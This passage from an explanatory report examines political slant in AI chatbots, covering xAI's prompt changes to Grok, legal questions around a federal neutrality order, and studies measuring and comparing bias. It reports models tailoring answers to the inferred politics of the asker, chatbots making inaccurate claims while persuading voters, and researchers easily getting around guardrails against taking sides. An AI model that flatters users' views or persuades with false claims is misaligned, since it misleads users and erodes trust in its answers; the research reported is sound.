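*The New York Times* tried to measure how these prompt changes had affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper's reporters gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with the different system prompts xAI had used over time. This comes close to isolating the effect of the prompt. By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy. But about a third, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

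Some changes followed Musk's complaints closely. On 10 July Grok named polarisation fuelled by misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead, a subject he often raises.

Musk can change a particular answer overnight, but he has had more trouble giving Grok a consistent outlook. The American Prospect (2025) reported that experts thought he was almost certainly changing the system prompt, the fine-tuning or both, and argued that the associations between concepts inside a model make this difficult. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket when users showed it a sample Virginia ballot. The evidence was a few screenshots and the writer's own attempt, but the complaint shows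 that some conservatives did not see Grok as a reliable ally.

A year later, researchers from the group Convovo and Cornell University's Tapan Parikh asked Grok 4.7 through the API to pick candidates in the midterm elections, and it mostly chose Republicans. The lean seems to have come from its web searches. Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When the researchers switched off web search for 30 races, Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The test does not show whether xAI steered Grok towards those sources or the model found them by itself.

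Musk does not seem to have stopped Grok from criticising him, either. In November 2026, it rebuked him on X for his friendly exchanges with a man described as a Nazi in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026).

Musk's most ambitious project may be his attempt to supply the reference text that models learn from and look up. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that a language model writes and maintains, as an alternative to Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that it had stopped reviewing proposed edits in April 2026 without announcing it. The halt left the contents entirely to xAI and its model for as long as it lasted, though it was not in itself a political slant. Outsiders learned of it only because the two researchers went looking.

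### xAI's defence

xAI's best defence is that it shows people its instructions. The company said it leaves its system prompts unprotected because users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do", in a post that Willison quotes. Most competitors disclosed less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released nothing for their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for its consumer apps but not for its API.

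Grok may have the longest list of known prompt changes partly because xAI published its prompts. *The New York Times* could rerun xAI's old prompts because they were available, but nobody could do the same for ChatGPT or Gemini. Still, xAI began publishing them only after its second scandal, and people discovered the February and May incidents from Grok's own output.

xAI's published record of Grok's prompts also has gaps. The company blamed the July posts partly on an instruction that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but Willison could not find that sentence anywhere in the published prompts. He attributed this to a manual process for updating the public copy and suggested automating it. In October 2026 the Convovo researchers noticed that their requests to Grok's API included about 1,240 tokens that they had not written and could not read or remove.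 They could not tell whether these were harmless directions for using the search tool or political instructions.

Even a complete set of prompts would reveal nothing about the training text, the fine-tuning examples or the guidelines for raters. If published prompts attract too much criticism, a company can get a similar result through fine-tuning, which outsiders can't see.

### One owner or one government

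Civil-society groups conclude from Grok that an owner's slant is harder to scrutinise in a chatbot than in a newspaper. Every newspaper reader sees the same page, which critics can quote, while a chatbot's answers are mostly private and the company can change them for everyone in an afternoon. Google's pictures of Vikings had already raised this worry on the right. The researcher Renée DiResta describes that failure as something between the prompt and the result that overrode what the user wanted, in favour of what the AI's creator thought the user should have. Her description also fits Grok's replies about South Africa.

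Officials can push every major company in the same direction at once, which Musk cannot do. But voters can remove an administration and courts can review its decisions, while Musk answers to very few people. Groups that agree that concentrated control is dangerous have therefore proposed quite different remedies.

Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, focuses on Grok's owner, Musk. It cites Trump's order to argue that the government should not use Grok. This is awkward, because an official who accepted that reasoning could next use it against a chatbot that Public Citizen likes. The group can fairly reply that it is asking the administration to obey its own rule.

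The Center for Democracy and Technology worries more about the government. When the order came out, it objected to officials acting as a ministry of truth for AI, and that broader concern underlies its complaint about a vague standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in 2025 that the order would lead companies to abandon work on reducing racial and gender bias, and so make their models less accurate. The foundation later joined the call for GSA to delete the principles.

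FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, often defends conservative speakers on university campuses, and it distrusts government control of AI whichever party is in power. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, told a congressional committee in 2024 that regulatory overreach was the most chilling threat the government posed in this field. FIRE would rely instead on existing laws against fraud and defamation. In 2025 it joined the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit, in offering $1 million in grants for open-source projects that help people use AI to seek the truth. More competition would reduce any single owner's influence, but small projects will struggle to compete with a chatbot built into a social network.

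Independent testing needs much less cooperation from companies or officials. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested the default consumer models of six developers, including xAI. The institute asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones for each state it covered. It checked accuracy and sources rather than political viewpoint, but a similar test could track viewpoints over time and detect a change even if the company hid the cause.

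### Whether the order violates free speech

The free-speech objection to Trump's order depends on three claims: that companies have a constitutional right to decide what their chatbots express, that the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, and that it may not use its contracts to control what a vendor says elsewhere. No court appears to have ruled on the order, so the cases below are the closest guides.

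The Supreme Court has long protected editorial choices. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks could remove or demote posts. Texas defended its law as a remedy for bias against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, and that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased".

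A chatbot's answers are a harder case, because nobody at the company chooses each sentence. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE filed a brief arguing that it was. The free-speech claim is probably strongest for the parts that people write, such as a system prompt or the guidelines for raters. If it succeeds, it protects Musk as well, and Congress could not simply order xAI or OpenAI to make its chatbot neutral for the public.

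The second claim favours the administration. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Court allowed the government to fund family-planning clinics on the condition that they not counsel patients about abortion within the funded programme. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) it upheld a law requiring a federal arts agency to consider "decency" when awarding grants. The majority was more willing to accept a vague standard when the government funds work than when it regulates, which weakens the complaint that neutrality is too vague. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer questions about tax or benefits is also speaking to the public in its own name, so it has an interest in the chatbot's answers.

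*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) limits this power. Congress had required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they received money to fight HIV. The Court struck down the condition because it reached beyond the funded work and made the groups profess the government's belief as their own. By analogy, the government could demand a neutral model for the tax office but could not require the vendor to change the chatbot it sells to everyone else.

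The administration replies that the order doesn't require this, since vendors may sell other customers a different product. The order's text supports this reply, and so does *Rust*, where the clinics remained free to discuss abortion in separate facilities at their own expense. TechNet's complaint about the cost of a separate government product is therefore a better argument about policy than about the Constitution. A separate version may not cost much. A company can write another system prompt in an hour, and Rozado changed a model's politics through fine-tuning on a modest budget. The cost would be much higher if an agency objected to a slant that came from the original training text.

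A challenge to the whole order would probably fail, but a vendor could have a good case against a particular use of it. *Finley* left open what would happen if officials used subsidies to punish disfavoured viewpoints. A vendor could support the claim that officials had this purpose by citing the order's description of DEI as a dogma, along with any evidence that agencies tolerated a right-wing slant in Grok while punishing a left-wing one in other chatbots. Informal pressure can also break the law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to cut ties with it over its advocacy of gun rights.

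The government also has less room to act when it is not the customer. In July 2026 The New Republic criticised a statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, which said that ideologically slanted AI may deceive consumers. The FTC argued that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Its only example of a company that might be tempted to slant its answers was Anthropic, and it mentioned xAI only in a footnote about how companies advertise their accuracy. The government can punish a company for false advertising. But if the FTC took action against a publicly sold chatbot over its political outlook, it could not defend itself as a buyer choosing a product, and *Moody* would be a serious obstacle.

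The main difficulty for a company that loses federal business would be proving retaliation. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) involved a rubbish haulier who said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but that the government wins if it can show it would have ended the contract anyway. GSA's final clause would make that easier to show because it gives agencies wide discretion to suspend a model. The Court also left open whether companies bidding for new contracts have the same protection, so a vendor that never got the contract might find it even harder to sue.

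## What newer tests measure, and whether a chatbot can be neutral

Trump's order, the complaints about Grok and any future lawsuit over retaliation all depend on someone being able to tell whether a chatbot is slanted. Since 2025, researchers have relied less on quizzes and more on the kind of answers users see. They still find a left lean in most models, but its size depends heavily on the question, who seems to be asking, and what the researchers count as neutral.

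### Whether the lean persists

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects including school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. They then asked more than 10,000 Americans which way the responses leaned (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven.

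The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a left-wing slant, because Democrats have no obvious motive to see a slant towards their own side, while Republicans may only be reacting to a fact they dislike. Both groups rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, although Musk had promised an unbiased chatbot. OpenAI's models came first, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

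*The Washington Post* built on this work in June 2026, when it put political questions to six leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and DeepSeek's model also leaned strongly left. Grok took the left's side more often than the right's, as did Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93% of cases. The lean therefore persisted 11 months after Trump's order, though agencies had until March to update their procurement procedures.

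Quizzes have produced similar results. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as power shifted in Washington. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. The other chatbots also had guardrails against taking sides, but the researchers easily got around them.

In October 2026 the Convovo researchers got a very different result from Grok, in the test that revealed its reliance on a Christian voter guide. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol through the API. They asked both models about each of 479 races three times and told them not to hedge. GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, but *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) points out that these figures leave out refusals and minor candidates. Of all 1,437 answers from each model, GPT named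 a Democrat in about 75% and Grok named a Republican in about 66%.

That is still a very large gap, but it doesn't contradict the *Post*'s result, because giving an argument about a policy is a different task from searching the web and naming a candidate. The researchers also ran all 479 races without search, this time listing each candidate's name and party. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. This doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the researchers both removed search and added the candidates' details.

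Both companies' consumer apps declined to answer the same question. OpenAI told TechCrunch that tests through the API do not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. This is a fair reply as far as ordinary voters are concerned, but many businesses build products on the API, and their customers could get these answers.

### Whether the lean is a fixed trait

People answer a political quiz from opinions they already hold, but a language model may infer who is asking and give the answer that person wants, a tendency known as sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this possibility in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, using 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

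They began with plain questions from three questionnaires, one of them the Political Compass, and all six models leaned left on all three. They then took the 500 Pew questions that divide Democrats and Republicans most and put a sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," without changing the question or its answer options. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether each answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

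| Person asking | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One conservative sentence about the user moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican side. The progressive sentence had much less effect, partly because the models started on the Democratic side and had less room to move in that direction.

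Törnberg and Schimmel think another reason is that the models already treated the person asking as somebody on the left. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer that person wanted to hear. When the asker wasn't introduced, the models picked the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat and 19% when introduced as a conservative Republican. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic, and many cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. If this reading is right, the standard tests partly measure how models tailor their answers to academics.

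The experiment is strong evidence that models adapt to the asker, but weaker evidence that this explains the default lean. The phrase "As a conservative Republican" could work as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right, whereas a model with firm left-wing views should have resisted. But the same pattern would appear if all six models had obeyed the instruction and ended up in much the same place, since those that started furthest left had furthest to move. The researchers accept that instruction-following probably contributed. The models' guesses about the asker are also ambiguous evidence, since a left-leaning model might predict that people want the Democratic answer only because it treats that answer as correct.

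One of the researchers' own checks raises a bigger problem for their explanation. They described the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree answering a survey, or a student doing civics homework. The student description made no real difference. The other two moved the answers to the right, but by less than a tenth as much as describing the asker as a conservative Republican did. So the lean does not seem to require an academic audience, although two of the three descriptions involved surveys. It looks more like a default that a user can reverse by declaring conservative politics.

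Few users state their party when they ask a question, but ChatGPT can remember clues to it from earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton researchers for the Algorithms+Elections Project, tested the effect of this memory. In the four days before the midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

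Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The direction fits Törnberg and Schimmel's account, but the effect is far smaller than theirs. Some answers moved much further. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary. The questions were mostly about candidates and news rather than the model's opinions, which may partly explain the small effect.

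In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models vote on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, then compared the results with how the parties had voted. The models' votes placed them on the left or in the centre, and the models were biased against right-wing conservative parties. The lean therefore also appears outside American questionnaires. But voting for or against a motion is still a forced choice, so this test is open to the same objection as the Political Compass.

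### Whether a lean is an error

Thilo Hagendorff, who studies the ethics of AI, thinks critics are wrong to treat chatbots' leftward lean as a fault. Companies train their models to be honest and harmless. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), he argues that these goals imply a commitment to fairness, inclusion, avoiding harm and respecting evidence, which he says agree more with progressive principles than with right-wing ones. He concludes that a model that meets the goals will lean left, and that removing the lean will make it less honest or more harmful.

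The argument works best for questions of fact. Vaccines do not cause autism, and fraud did not decide the 2020 presidential election. A chatbot that treated either question as unsettled would be wrong, even if many people found the correct answer biased. If a test contains more of the right's common errors than of the left's, an accurate model will look left-leaning. But the argument justifies only correct answers. Progressives also hold false beliefs, and an accurate model would have to contradict those too.

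The principle of harmlessness settles far fewer questions of value than Hagendorff's argument requires. Hall cited the death penalty as a subject on which people may agree about the facts but disagree about which values matter most. In the Stanford and Dartmouth study, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer favoring abolition because executions leave no second chance. Harrison notes that the answer omitted victims' families and the possibility that the death penalty deters murder. Someone who wants to prevent harm could worry about executing an innocent person or about failing to deter a killer. In the abortion debate, people disagree about whether a fetus can be a victim of harm at all. Avoiding harm leads to a left-wing position on these questions only after someone has decided whose harm counts and how much.

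The test results also fit poorly with Hagendorff's word "inevitability." Google trains its models to be honest and harmless too, yet Gemini gave both sides in nearly all of the *Post*'s cases. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave mostly Republican answers to a self-described conservative. If the models' default answers had followed from honesty and harmlessness, the user's stated politics should not have changed them.

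Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that telling a model to take a neutral stance made people see less bias in its answers and rate them as better. One of Google's models was able to answer neutrally on the death penalty without saying anything false, by giving strong arguments for both sides and pointing out that the states remain divided.

Neutral wording has drawbacks, though, and Hall calls it "not a panacea". A model that always hedges may favour the status quo, and it would mislead people on subjects where the evidence is clear. Users' ratings cannot show which subjects those are, because people may see a correct answer as biased, and an answer that seems balanced may be wrong. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that technology executives are left to decide the political direction of their models until researchers have better tools.

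### What the companies count as neutral

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their own tests, and they define neutrality differently. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. One of the conservative questions on immigration began "Our country is being invaded". Its liberal counterpart asked why America funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. OpenAI then had GPT-5 grade the answers for five faults:

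- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other when the user has not asked for one side;
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI's test scores bias from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI judges answers against its own rulebook, the Model Spec, and even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate that standard scored above zero.

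OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes, homework and computer code, so the figure doesn't show how often political answers are biased. OpenAI did not give that rate, and it left out answers that depend on web search.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model treats the two political sides alike. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to defend the Democrats' health policy and another to defend the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

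Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, graded its own answers as well as those of its competitors. When Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, the two graders agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. The two models also disagreed about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. The comparison between companies was also not quite equal, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

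A model can do well on Anthropic's test and still have a political slant. It could write equally good essays for both parties on request, then side with the left whenever somebody asks an open question. A chatbot can also avoid showing a slant by declining a quiz, but both companies count unjustified refusals as a fault.

The company Vetto used another definition, testing whether models stay neutral through political conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user. Its benchmark deserves less weight because it comes from a single company and uses AI models as judges. It ranked Grok first of five models and Gemini last, almost the reverse of the users' ratings.

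| Test | What counts as neutral | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | People see no slant | Most slanted | Least slanted | Second most slanted |
| *Washington Post* | The answer gives both sides | Most skewed | Both sides in 93% of cases | More left than right |
| Anthropic | Both sides get equal help | 89% | 97% | 96% |
| Vetto | The model stays neutral in a long conversation | 34% | 30% | 72% |

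The tests disagree partly because they used different versions of the models. Still, an agency could find a test to support either buying Grok or rejecting it. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic date from late 2025, and both companies have since released several newer models.

### Whether slanted answers change minds

Chatbots instructed to persuade can change people's political opinions. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, roughly two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect researchers had measured for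 video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

David Rand of Cornell University, one of the researchers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the models persuade because they "come up with facts or factual claims" and explain them clearly. Some of those claims were inaccurate, and in the American experiment and similar ones in Canada and Poland, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for their opponents.

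These chatbots were campaigning, which ChatGPT and its competitors do not normally do. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) tested something closer to ordinary use. In that study, 935 registered voters discussed the presidential candidates with models that had not been told to persuade anyone, and the Democratic candidate's lead among the voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This suggests that a default lean can influence people, but the study compared the same voters before and after the conversations, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

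Chatbots' effect on an election also depends on how many people use them for election information. Survey estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for this range from 8% (Pew Research Center) to 40% (National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center). Algorithms+Elections Project attributes the difference to how the pollsters phrased the question. Both figures may miss some people who read the AI summaries in search results, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes.

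If all of those users talked to a chatbot that openly campaigned for the same candidate, and each moved by 3.9 points, the national average would shift by about 0.3 points on the 100-point scale with 8% of adults using AI this way, or by about 1.6 points with 40%. Ordinary chatbot answers are much less one-sided, so the present effect is probably smaller. It could still matter in a very close race, and it would grow if more voters relied on chatbots or if an owner set one to campaign.
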